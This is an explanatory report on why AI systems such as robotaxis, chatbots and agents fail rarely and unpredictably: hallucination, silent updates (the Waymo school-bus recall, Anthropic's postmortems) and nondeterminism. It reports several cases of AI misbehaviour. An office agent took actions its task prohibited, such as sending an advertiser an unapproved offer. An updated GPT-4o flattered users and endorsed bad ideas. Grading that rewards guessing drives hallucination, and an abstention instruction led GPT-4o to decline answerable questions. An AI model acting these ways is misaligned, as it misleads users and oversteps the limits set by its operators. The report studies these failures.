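With an s of 20%, a billion examples and a δ of zero, the two middle terms each subtract about half a percentage point, so the floor is roughly 19%. With only a million examples, the term containing N grows to about 12 points, which makes the guarantee much weaker. δ is usually small in a base model, because if it were large, simply rescaling the model's probabilities would lower its average error, and training would normally have done this already. The bound is therefore another consequence of training models to reduce average error. The earlier proof in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* covered neither questions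 put to the model nor the answer "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) separates that proof's conclusion that a calibrated model must hallucinate from its conclusion that it does so at about the rate given by the missing mass.

The bound only partly supports the second explanation. A question about a birthday is familiar in form, but the answer is a rare fact, and Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong.

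The floor also disappears if a model may decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that looks up a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic with a calculator and answers "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is not calibrated in their sense. They therefore reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable for all language models and blame its persistence largely on how developers grade models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guessed whenever it was unsure would outscore an otherwise identical one that gave that answer.

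Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question, award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. For a model that is 80% confident, the expected score from answering is then 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so it would do better to say "I don't know".

Declining to answer has a drawback too. In a small experiment, *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) instructed older OpenAI models to abstain when they lacked evidence. GPT-4o stopped giving unsupported answers in the main 50-question test, but it also declined 10% of the questions it could have answered. This is less of a problem for a chatbot than for a robotaxi, which has to do something at every moment.

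### Whether greater capability removes these errors

Some of these errors could be faults of weaker models that better models don't share. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 a very common type of question, how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Language models process text in chunks rather than single letters, which makes the letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a better model that reasons in writing before it answers, spells out the word and counts reliably.

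*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) builds on a similar expectation. It proposes finding a model's "reliability frontier", the hardest benchmark on which it makes no mistakes, and gives single-digit multiplication as a task that models can generally get right every time. If errors disappeared in order of difficulty, each new model would move this frontier to a harder benchmark and make no mistakes on anything easier.

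*Humanity's First Exam* supports part of this. Across the 18 models, the share of families a model can solve within four tries exceeded the share it passes under the strict measure by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points, so better models can be far more consistent. But errors do not disappear in the order people would expect. Kelly and colleagues contrast these failures with leading models' recent achievements, including a gold-medal performance at the world finals of a university programming contest and formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Yet Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed only 73.7% of the exam's families, according to Faisal.

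Extra reasoning fixed letter counting, but Kelly and colleagues found that it brought far smaller gains on visual questions than on text and symbols. This would be expected if the model had misread the image at the start, since further reasoning about a wrong count does not correct it. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions, also found consistent weaknesses in tasks that people do easily. It argues that such a test should establish whether people can solve a question independently of how models perform on it, which partly answers the worry that *Humanity's First Exam* merely collects known failures.

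Neither test is good evidence of the error rates of robotaxis, whose perception software is built for driving and combines data from several sensors over time. For language models, though, the newest results support only a weaker form of the objection. Greater capability has removed some kinds of error and made others less frequent, but the best models still get some easy questions wrong. Wider use can also cancel the gain. If a new model cuts the failure rate from one in 1,000 episodes to one in 10,000 while the number of episodes grows tenfold, users will report as many failures as before.

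## Third explanation: the software had changed

Unlike the first two explanations, this one involves a change in the system itself. Companies keep updating the software in robotaxis and chatbots, so a long good record may come mostly from versions no longer in use. An ordinary road or request can lead to a failure that last month's version would have avoided. Users often have no way of knowing that the software has changed. A silent update is a change to the model, its settings or the software around it that the company does not announce or that users cannot see.

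In a chatbot service, the version, v, includes the model, the standing instructions the company adds to each conversation, the code that trims old messages, the program that picks each word and the equipment that sends requests to servers. Even if the model is good, a fault in any of the other parts can make it give bad answers.

### A release that drove past school buses

Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a stopped school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It then drove on to clear the path while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The feature was older than the release but had not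 caused this behavior before. Waymo gave this account in its December recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The first event that Waymo attributes to the fault happened on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had folded back. In October the company saw that its cars were passing school buses more often, and its engineers found the cause. On October 30 a safety committee decided to release a repair outside the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it in stages between November 5 and November 17. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations, all from September 25 to November 14, and to no collisions.

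Every one of those cars had the fault, yet it rarely showed. NHTSA put Waymo's driving that autumn at about 2 million miles a week, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Over the nine weeks from mid-September to November 17, that makes one citation per 1.5 million miles, or about one in 300,000 five-mile rides. (The true rate of violations was higher, since the event of September 22 led to no citation.)

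The fault may not explain every violation from that period. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that school bus cameras in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations between August 19 and November 14. Atlanta's schools counted nine, according to Education Week (2026), but their count starts in May, three months before the release.

The staged repair also makes some of the evidence hard to interpret. In a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, the Austin school district complained that five of the 19 violations came after November 5, when the company wrote to reassure it about the problem. All five happened by November 14, while Waymo was still installing the repair. Any of those cars may have been running the old software, so the five violations don't show whether the repair worked.

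Violations after November 17 are better evidence because, by Waymo's dates, every affected car had the repair by then. On December 1 a car passed a bus that had been flashing its lights for nearly a minute, according to a school official quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district had counted 24 violations by the middle of January, five more than two months earlier. At the district's earlier average of 1.5 a week, there would have been nine new violations if about six of the weeks since mid-November were school weeks. Even if the repair had changed nothing, there would then be about a 12% chance of seeing five or fewer. The Austin numbers suggest an improvement but are too small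 to establish one.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one of the later violations. On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children in Austin. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. To a bystander, the failure would have looked the same as the one in October, but this time the repaired software did stop the car, which moved only after a person gave it a wrong answer.

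The board is also investigating a violation two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route, and another on March 25, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. Koopman estimates in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the board's final report will probably take 12 to 24 months.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into whether the repair was adequate. It covers 2,895 cars, and most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished the repair, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA keeps the total confidential. Waymo replies that it has had no citations since March. The August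 release is therefore a good explanation for the autumn 2025 cluster, but it does not explain January 12, and nobody has yet published the causes of the other later incidents.

### Three overlapping faults in a chatbot service

A chatbot's operator depends on tests and complaints to notice when its answers get slightly worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how both fell short in August and September 2025, when three faults overlapped in the software that runs the company's model, Claude.

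From August 5, the first fault sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer conversations, of up to a million tokens (the chunks of text that a language model processes). At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29 a routine change to how the service spreads its load sent more short requests to those servers, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the share reached 16%. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

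The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had reached the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages tended to go there too. Suppose each user sends 100 messages and 0.8% of all messages are misrouted. If each message were routed independently, 55% of users would have at least one misrouted, and usually only one or two. If all of a user's messages went to the same server, 0.8% of users would have all 100 misrouted and everyone else would have none. The average is the same in both cases, but in the second a few people find the service badly degraded, and nearly everyone they ask has noticed nothing.

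The second fault began on August 25 with a wrong setting on some servers. An optimization meant to save time occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A few users who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and others got obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

The third fault originated in an earlier repair. To produce text, a language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software around it picks one at random from the most likely. In December 2024 Anthropic found that on one type of chip, the software occasionally dropped the most probable token, even in a mode that should always choose it. The model computed its probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, the program that translates code for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits for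 speed. Steps that should have produced the same top token then sometimes produced different ones, and the software dropped the most probable token. Engineers added a workaround.

In late August 2025 they rewrote this code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. The workaround had also been hiding a different bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (how many requests the chip handles together), that method returned completely wrong results. The bug appeared and disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next, so a user could reasonably have attributed the failure to chance.

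The compiler bug and the school-bus fault arose in much the same way. Engineers changed one part of a system, and the change exposed a problem in an older part that had caused no trouble before. A test of the new part alone could have found nothing wrong.

Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks and spot checks, then releases it to a small "canary" group before everyone else. The benchmarks did not detect the damage, in part because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and their results were noisy. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The faults affected different models and platforms at different rates, so the complaints did not suggest a single cause. Complaints jumped on August 29, but the team did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, which looked like ordinary maintenance. Anthropic has since said it will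 run quality tests continuously on the live service, where routing errors can appear.

### Changes around an unchanged model

In March and April 2026, Claude's users again complained of worse answers, and this time Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in its products. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* notes that the API, through which developers reach the models directly, was unaffected. The models' weights, the numbers set during training, had not changed.

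On March 4 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. It did this because long thinking had sometimes made the program look frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had slightly reduced the model's intelligence and made waits much shorter, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind the loss of intelligence. A notice in the program explained the change, but most users left the setting at medium. Anthropic restored the old default on April 7.

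The March 26 change was meant to save time when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, when the session resumed. Because of a bug, it did so again on every later turn, so the model had less and less record of why it had acted as it did. Users found it forgetful and repetitive. The bug had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It arose only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to how the program displays reasoning suppressed it in most sessions that engineers tried. The engineers took more than a week to find the cause and shipped the fix on April 10.

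On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code telling the model to write no more than 25 words between actions and, unless a task needed more, no more than 100 in its final answer. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. Engineers later ran a wider set of tests, removing the instructions line by line. One test showed that this line caused a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic withdrew it on April 20.

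These changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. They also limit what a user can infer from a model's name. Someone who had used Opus 4.6 since February was still using the same weights in April, but the model's performance record had noticeably changed.

A faulty update to the model itself can also pass testing. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later. The company said that its standard tests and a small user trial had looked good. It also said that it had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the test and trial results.

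Complaints like these cannot always be traced to an update. On October 27, 2026, OpenAI posted a notice titled *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance*, which lists three affected parts of its API but gives no cause. Such a notice confirms a problem with the service but is not evidence that the software had changed.

### How many episodes it takes to notice

Part of the difficulty is arithmetic. Suppose an update raises the failure rate from p₁ to p₂, and the company compares n episodes on the old version with n on the new one. The number it needs is approximately

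n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms in a two-sided test to 5% of comparisons in which nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the company an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of the stated size.

For a rise from 1 to 2 failures per 1,000 episodes, n is about 23,500 episodes per version. The old version produces about 24 failures and the new one about 47. The difference between two such counts typically varies by about 8 through chance, so a gap of 23 or 24 stands out, but not by a wide margin. For a rise from 1 to 2 per 100,000, the company needs the same numbers of failures, which take a hundred times as many episodes to collect, or about 2.35 million per version.

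A robotaxi service with 500,000 rides a week that put half its fleet on each version would need more than nine weeks for the comparison. Few companies would put half their passengers on untried software. If only 5% of rides used the new version, the comparison would take about 40 weeks, even if years of records had already established the old version's rate exactly. By then the company would probably have shipped several more releases. Large faults are much easier to catch. Detecting a tenfold rise, from 1 to 10 per 100,000 rides, takes only about 107,000 rides per version.

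Tests before release have the same limit. If the 3% drop that Anthropic found had been a fall from 70% to 67% of tasks solved, detecting it reliably would have taken a separate set of about 3,800 tasks for each version. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces that number, because differences in task difficulty cancel out.

The number of rides a company needs to detect a worse update depends heavily on which failures it counts. Suppose a fleet has 10 failures of all kinds per 100,000 rides, one of which is passing a stopped school bus, and an update doubles the bus failures. The total rises only from 10 to 11, so the company needs about 16.5 million rides per version to detect the change. If it counts bus failures separately, it again needs only 2.35 million. A simulator reduces the number further. If one ride in 1,000 encounters a stopped school bus, the failure rate per encounter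 has risen from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100, and about 2,300 simulated encounters per version are enough to detect that. Waymo found its fault within weeks because it was tracking how often its cars passed buses with the stop arm out. Both methods require somebody to think of school buses beforehand.

The formula also assumes that episodes are independent, but with sticky routing they are not. A hundred bad answers to one user are closer to one piece of evidence than to 100, so the company needs correspondingly more data.

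### Updates as repairs

Updates also remove faults, so a company that stopped updating to avoid new failures would keep all its old ones. Waymo repaired the school-bus fault with an update. In 2026 it did the same after a collision in which one of its cars had followed a police officer's directions and something then briefly obstructed the officer. The company completed that update on November 6, about two weeks before it filed the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

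The reply is right about averages. If a release removes four of a fleet's ten failures per million rides and adds one of a new kind, the rate falls from ten to seven, and nearly everyone should want it. But the new failure can occur where the old version was reliable, and a passenger's experience of the old version gives no warning of it. Because the cars share software, the improvement and the new failure both arrive suddenly. An Austin school official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but that the Waymo cars "were not learning". A ticket to one robotaxi changes nothing until the next release, which can change every car in the fleet.

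The third explanation applies only where an earlier version of the software would have handled the same case, so fixing a failure with an update does not show that an update caused it. By Waymo's account, the school-bus fault meets that condition. The recall over freeway construction zones does not clearly meet it, because the notice NHTSA published covers software dating from March 2022 to May 2026 and names no release that introduced the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo finished that repair in June and that its cars were involved in eleven more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9. A later release could have undone part of the repair, or the repair may never have covered those closures.

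### Controlling changes

Staged release is the most common precaution. The company gives a new version to a small part of its fleet or its users, watches for trouble and then widens the release. This limits the harm from large faults, but the first stage is usually too small to reveal rare ones. Waymo's August release took about four weeks to reach most of its cars, and the first known school-bus event came about a week after that. Staging also delays repairs, because the last cars to be updated keep the fault for longer. After the problems of spring 2026, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts for any change that might make its products less intelligent, with "soak periods" in which the change stays at a limited stage for a set time.

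Customers can partly protect themselves by version pinning, which means requesting one dated version of a model and staying on it until they have tested the next. Pinning usually keeps the weights unchanged, but little else, so it would not have helped anyone in August 2025, when the faults were in the servers and the code that picks tokens. It also delays improvements, and robotaxi passengers cannot pin the software version.

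Regulators can ask for a plan before the changes happen. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI medical device submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Under the FDA's final guidance of December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes and how the maker will develop, test and release each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. A company that sells software for reading chest X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new machines and set a minimum accuracy for each retrained version. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the maker can release changes that follow it without a new application.

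Such a plan covers the changes a maker foresees, and no one foresaw that better predictions of traffic would send cars past school buses. It could still have helped if it had required every release to pass a fixed set of school-bus tests, whatever the release was meant to change. It would also have given investigators a dated record of versions to compare with the violations. Under US vehicle regulation, manufacturers instead certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA steps in when it suspects a defect. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025) shows that on November 24, 2025, a week after Waymo had repaired its last car, the head of NHTSA's defects office was still asking the company by email whether it had developed a fix.

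## Fourth explanation: the same system can act differently each time

In this explanation, the situation, x, and the software version, v, stay the same. The system chooses its outputs or actions partly by chance (engineers call such a system a stochastic policy), and this time the chance element, z, produced a bad one. A user who repeats the request word for word may get a good answer, so the failure is hard to reproduce and easily dismissed.

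### How a language model draws each token

The random draw by which the software around a language model picks each token is called sampling. Each token joins the text, and the model then calculates new probabilities for the next one. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens:

p′ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Here pᵢ is the model's original probability for token i, and p′ᵢ is the probability the software uses. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. At a temperature of 0.5 these become 99%, 1% and 0.01%, and at a temperature of 2 they become 70%, 22% and 7%. At temperature zero the software takes the most likely token every time.

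Unlikely errors become likely over a long answer. If nonsensical tokens have a combined probability of 1% at each step, a 500-token answer will contain at least one of them more than 99% of the time. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes two common remedies. The software can draw only from the k most probable tokens, or only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Either rule removes most nonsensical tokens, but not plausible wrong ones, such as the wrong month in a date.

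Always choosing the most likely token would avoid the random draw, but it tends to produce repetitive text, which is one reason developers use sampling.

### Why answers still vary at temperature zero

The same question often gets different answers even at temperature zero, where there is no random draw. The best-known explanation is Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025).

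The variation starts with rounding, because computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits. The result of a long addition can therefore depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds the first 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010.

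The order of addition depends on the batch size. With a large batch of requests, each of the chip's cores can do the whole sum for one request. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits a single sum among several cores and then adds up the parts. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, so their requests can change the last digit of a number in the calculation for yours.

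He rejects a more common explanation, that parallel cores finish, and so add their results, in an unpredictable order. Chips can work that way, but the calculations that produce a language model's output usually don't. When He multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on a graphics chip, every result was identical to the last bit. A server that received the same requests in the same batches would also repeat its answers exactly. The variation belongs to z only because no user would count other people's traffic as part of the situation.

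A change in the last digit usually has no effect because the most likely token stays the same, but it can change the output when two tokens are almost tied. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model writing a recipe. After "sugar, flour, and", the model gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A small rounding difference can reverse their order, and the rest of the recipe then continues from "butter" instead of "eggs".

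To measure the effect, He sent a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model returned 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

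He then replaced the routines that do the additions with "batch-invariant" ones, which add in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the new routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after one improvement. He had put little effort into optimizing the new routines. According to Joshi and colleagues, later systems have narrowed the gap but still run noticeably slower in deterministic mode.

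Queens is part of New York City, so both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct. Most variation of this sort is harmless to a reader, who only needs the meaning to stay the same. It becomes a problem when a small difference in wording leads to a different action.

### How one early difference grows

A chatbot's answer may be only a few hundred tokens long, but an agent that fixes software or runs an office inbox produces many thousands, and each token becomes part of the input for all the later ones. If a task involves 200 choices and each has a 1% chance of going differently on a second attempt, the two attempts will make all the same choices about 13% of the time.

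In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tracked these splits in 60,000 attempts to fix reported bugs in real software. They gave three open models the same 500 tasks ten times each, in two different agent programs and at two temperatures. Attempts at the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of the text. For one model, the median split came at token 5 with normal sampling and at token 56 at temperature zero, so removing the random draw delayed the split but did not prevent it.

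In one pair of attempts at temperature zero, the model had to change how Django, a widely used web framework, steps through pages of results. The first 93 tokens of its reasoning were identical. Then, in one attempt, it wrote that it would search for the relevant class, and in the other, that it would check the source code. Neither phrase gave any sign of which attempt would fail. The first led the model to search a single file, and it then inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second led it to search the whole directory, look more closely at the code and make the change correctly.

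Many splits do no damage, since there is usually more than one way to finish a task and agents can notice and correct mistakes. The models in this study are also well behind the current best. But the mechanism doesn't depend on a model being weak, and longer tasks have more points where a split can happen.

### Robots that repeat a task

Many robots now sample their actions too. A common type of control program starts each movement from random numbers, called noise, and refines them in several steps into motor commands. Different noise can lead the robot to grasp the same cup differently.

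Tests with repeated trials show that results can vary widely. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026) ran an unchanged control program twice on one task with the same random seeds, the numbers that are supposed to fix every random draw in advance. The program succeeded in 14 of 16 trials in one run and 8 of 16 in the other. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tested the same trained programs on a real, low-cost robot arm, trying each of the same ten object placements twice. The second try succeeded in 39 of 56 cases (70%) when the first had succeeded, and in 23 of 44 (52%) when the first had failed. If the placement alone had determined the outcome, those figures would have been 100% and 0%, and if it had made no difference, they would have been about equal. The placement evidently mattered a little, but most of the variation came from something else.

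That other cause was not necessarily the robot's own sampling, because a companion study to *Distilling Instructions into Weights* found that even the first camera images differed between supposedly matched trials. In *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce a household robot program's published scores, even with its official files and seeds. The gap exceeded 27% on three tasks, and they suspect small changes in the simulator's lighting and shadows. These differences are part of x, even though a person watching the robot would call them luck.

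Average scores hide most of this variation. When *RoboDojo* (2026) repeated 18 real-world tasks in three rounds, the overall scores barely changed, but scores on several individual tasks varied much more. These robots are not cars, and a robotaxi's software may not choose its actions at random. But the camera images differ on every ride, so even a car with deterministic software could handle two apparently identical junctions differently.

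### Solved once and solved every time

Researchers use two measures to separate what an agent can do from what it does every time. The first, pass@k, is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k tries. The second, pass^k, is the share that it solves in all k. If an agent solves a given task with probability p and its tries are independent, that task contributes

pass@k: 1 − (1 − p)^k

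pass^k: p^k

and the score is the average over all tasks. Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers run each task m times and count the successes, c. They then estimate pass^k as the fraction of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes, which is C(c, k)/C(m, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If an agent succeeds in nine of ten runs, 36 of the 45 possible pairs contain two successes, so the task adds 0.8 to pass^2. All 45 pairs contain at least one success, so it adds 1 to pass@2.

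Three agents with the same 90% average can have very different scores:

| How success is spread over tasks | Average | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 90% of the time | 90% | about 100% | 43% |
| Eight tasks in ten always succeed, two succeed half the time | 90% | 99.9% | 80% |
| Nine tasks in ten always succeed, one never does | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The agent in the first row fails only by chance, so a customer who gives it the same job every week for eight weeks will probably see it fail at least once, whatever the job is. Chance plays no part in the last row, where the agent fails every time for one customer in ten and never for the rest.

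### What repeated runs of agents show

In the broadest study, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model tried every task five times on two benchmarks. One has 165 general assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. The other simulates airline customer service, and the researchers used only the 26 of its 50 tasks that an earlier check had found free of errors. They set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it.

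Over those 24 months the models became much more accurate, but their overall reliability improved only slightly, rising moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the general tasks. The overall score combines several qualities, including how well agents cope with rephrased instructions. Outcome consistency is the part that concerns chance. It is the average over the tasks of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of a task's five runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs end the same way, 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three do. Outcome consistency stayed low throughout, and smaller models often scored as well as larger ones or better.

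Some of that result comes from the formula, which treats constant failure as perfect consistency. If a model improves from solving a task in none of five runs to solving it in four, its score on that task falls from 1 to 0.36, even though users would prefer the new model. Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure that does not depend on accuracy, and this one meets that goal, but it shouldn't be read as evidence that newer agents fail by chance more often. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task.

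The measures pass@k and pass^k avoid this difficulty. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* tested a desktop agent built on GPT-5. In ten tries, the agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once (pass@10), but only about 36% every time (pass^10). It therefore never solved about 22% of the tasks, and it solved the remaining 42% or so in some tries but not others.

The most recent figures come from Barres and colleagues, whose simulated office produced the advertiser case. On the 94 tasks for which all three runs received a grade, the best agent, Astra 6.2, solved 84.0% at least once and 50.0% every time. These percentages are not comparable with the desktop agent's, because three successes in a row are much easier than ten. If each task had carried the same 68.2% chance of success, the agent would have solved about 97% at least once and 32% every time. If chance had played no part,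 both figures would have been about 68%. The actual results lie roughly halfway between, so the agent's failures come from both fixed weaknesses and chance. Inconsistent grading explains little of the variation, because the grading model gave the same verdict every time on 98.1% of the runs it graded three times.

Astra solved 32 of the 94 tasks on some runs but not on others. In 16 of those 32, a failing run did something that the task prohibited, as in the advertiser task. Pass@3 is a misleading measure of usefulness for tasks like these because it counts a task as solved if any of three runs succeeds. A company would do the task only once, and a later success can't undo an email that has already been sent. Barres and colleagues ran nine models at two levels of reasoning effort, and the higher level led to 30% fewer failures to take a required action but only 10% fewer failures to avoid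 a prohibited one.

### Whether removing the randomness would help

If chance causes failures, an obvious remedy is to make the system deterministic. Thinking Machines Lab argues that engineers should treat nondeterminism as a bug and fix it. They could then replay a failure exactly, find its cause much faster, and check that a repair works on that case.

Making failures repeatable does not necessarily reduce their number, however. Suppose a company fixes every random draw in advance by choosing one seed for all its users. Before the change, the failure rate was an average over situations and seeds. Afterwards it is the rate for the chosen seed, which could be higher or lower but has the same expected value. An agent that used to fail every task 10% of the time would now fail about a tenth of the tasks every time and never fail the rest. This moves it from the first row of the table above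 to the last. Its pass^8 rises from 43% to 90%, which looks like a large gain in reliability, but it fails about as often as before.

Temperature zero always picks the most likely token, unlike an arbitrary seed, and can do better or worse than sampling. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* tested it on three open models, together with batch-invariant software. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. Each model still solved more tasks in a single run than it solved consistently across all three, so outcomes still varied, presumably because the simulated desktop did not behave identically each time. In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, which did not use batch-invariant software, temperature zero cut one model's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%, did not significantly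 change another's, and did not make the scores steadier from run to run.

One robot experiment shows that removing randomness can make a system either more or less reliable. In *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026) tested a robot arm that picked up a block in 80% of trials when it drew fresh noise for each action. They then tried six fixed sets of noise for 25 trials each. With the best set, the arm succeeded in 98% of 50 new trials. With another, it succeeded in two out of 50. Across 51 tasks, most of them in simulation, they found a fixed set that beat random noise in 46. So determinism can reduce failures considerably if somebody first tests which version of the behavior to keep. Twenty-five trials are enough to tell 98% from 80%, but far too few to choose between two versions that fail once in 100,000 rides. For failures that rare, the main obstacle is the amount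 of testing needed, which a later section works out.

Joshi and colleagues oppose deterministic output on principle. They argue that a language model is a set of probabilities rather than a single answer, and that testing one fixed answer per question hides the rare dangerous ones. A deterministic service would keep users from seeing those other answers, but only when they use the exact wording that somebody tested. The test gives little warning of how the model will respond to a slightly different wording. Determinism also helps attackers, since a prompt that gets past the safeguards once will do so every time.

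Retrying after a noticed failure also helps much more if failures are random. If a system fails at random on 1% of tries, the first try and the retry will both fail on only one request in 10,000. If the failure is deterministic, the retry fails the same way, and the user has to change the request to have any chance of success.

Even with sampling, simply retrying is often not the best remedy. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* let three stronger agents retry a failed task up to five times. For GPT-5, retrying after being told only that it had failed raised the share of tasks solved in all three repetitions from 45.4% to 55.7%. Clearer instructions without retries did slightly better, at 57.6%, and retries with specific feedback reached 63.2%. For another model, Kimi, these simple retries did better than clearer instructions (49.6% against 38.2%), so the best remedy depends on why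 the agent fails. The clearer instructions also drew on the test's grading rules, which ordinary users don't have. Retries help only if somebody notices the failure and it did no lasting damage, and neither was true of the email to the advertiser.

### When voting over several runs helps

A system can make several attempts, without waiting for a failure, and use the answer that most of them reach. Joshi and colleagues point to large gains from this method, called self-consistency, on school mathematics problems. The runs need to vary, because ten identical runs would be no more accurate than one.

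Suppose each run is right 90% of the time and the runs err independently. A majority of three is then right in

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%

of cases, so the error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%. With five runs it falls below 1%. But voting amplifies whatever the model is most likely to do. If each run is right only 40% of the time and the wrong runs all agree with each other, a majority of three is right just 35% of the time. When the wrong answers differ, the right one needs only to be more common than any single wrong one.

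Voting also works best when the answers are easy to compare, such as a number or a yes or no, and when the system votes before it acts. An agent could draft an email three times and send only what most drafts agree on. That would have failed in the advertiser case, because two of the three workdays included the unapproved offer. Under a stricter rule, the agent would act only when all three runs agree and otherwise ask a person. If the runs are independent and each is right 90% of the time, the agent would act correctly in 73% of cases and wrongly in at most 0.1%, and a person would decide the other 27%. That is a lot of work for routine email but may be reasonable for refunds or contracts.

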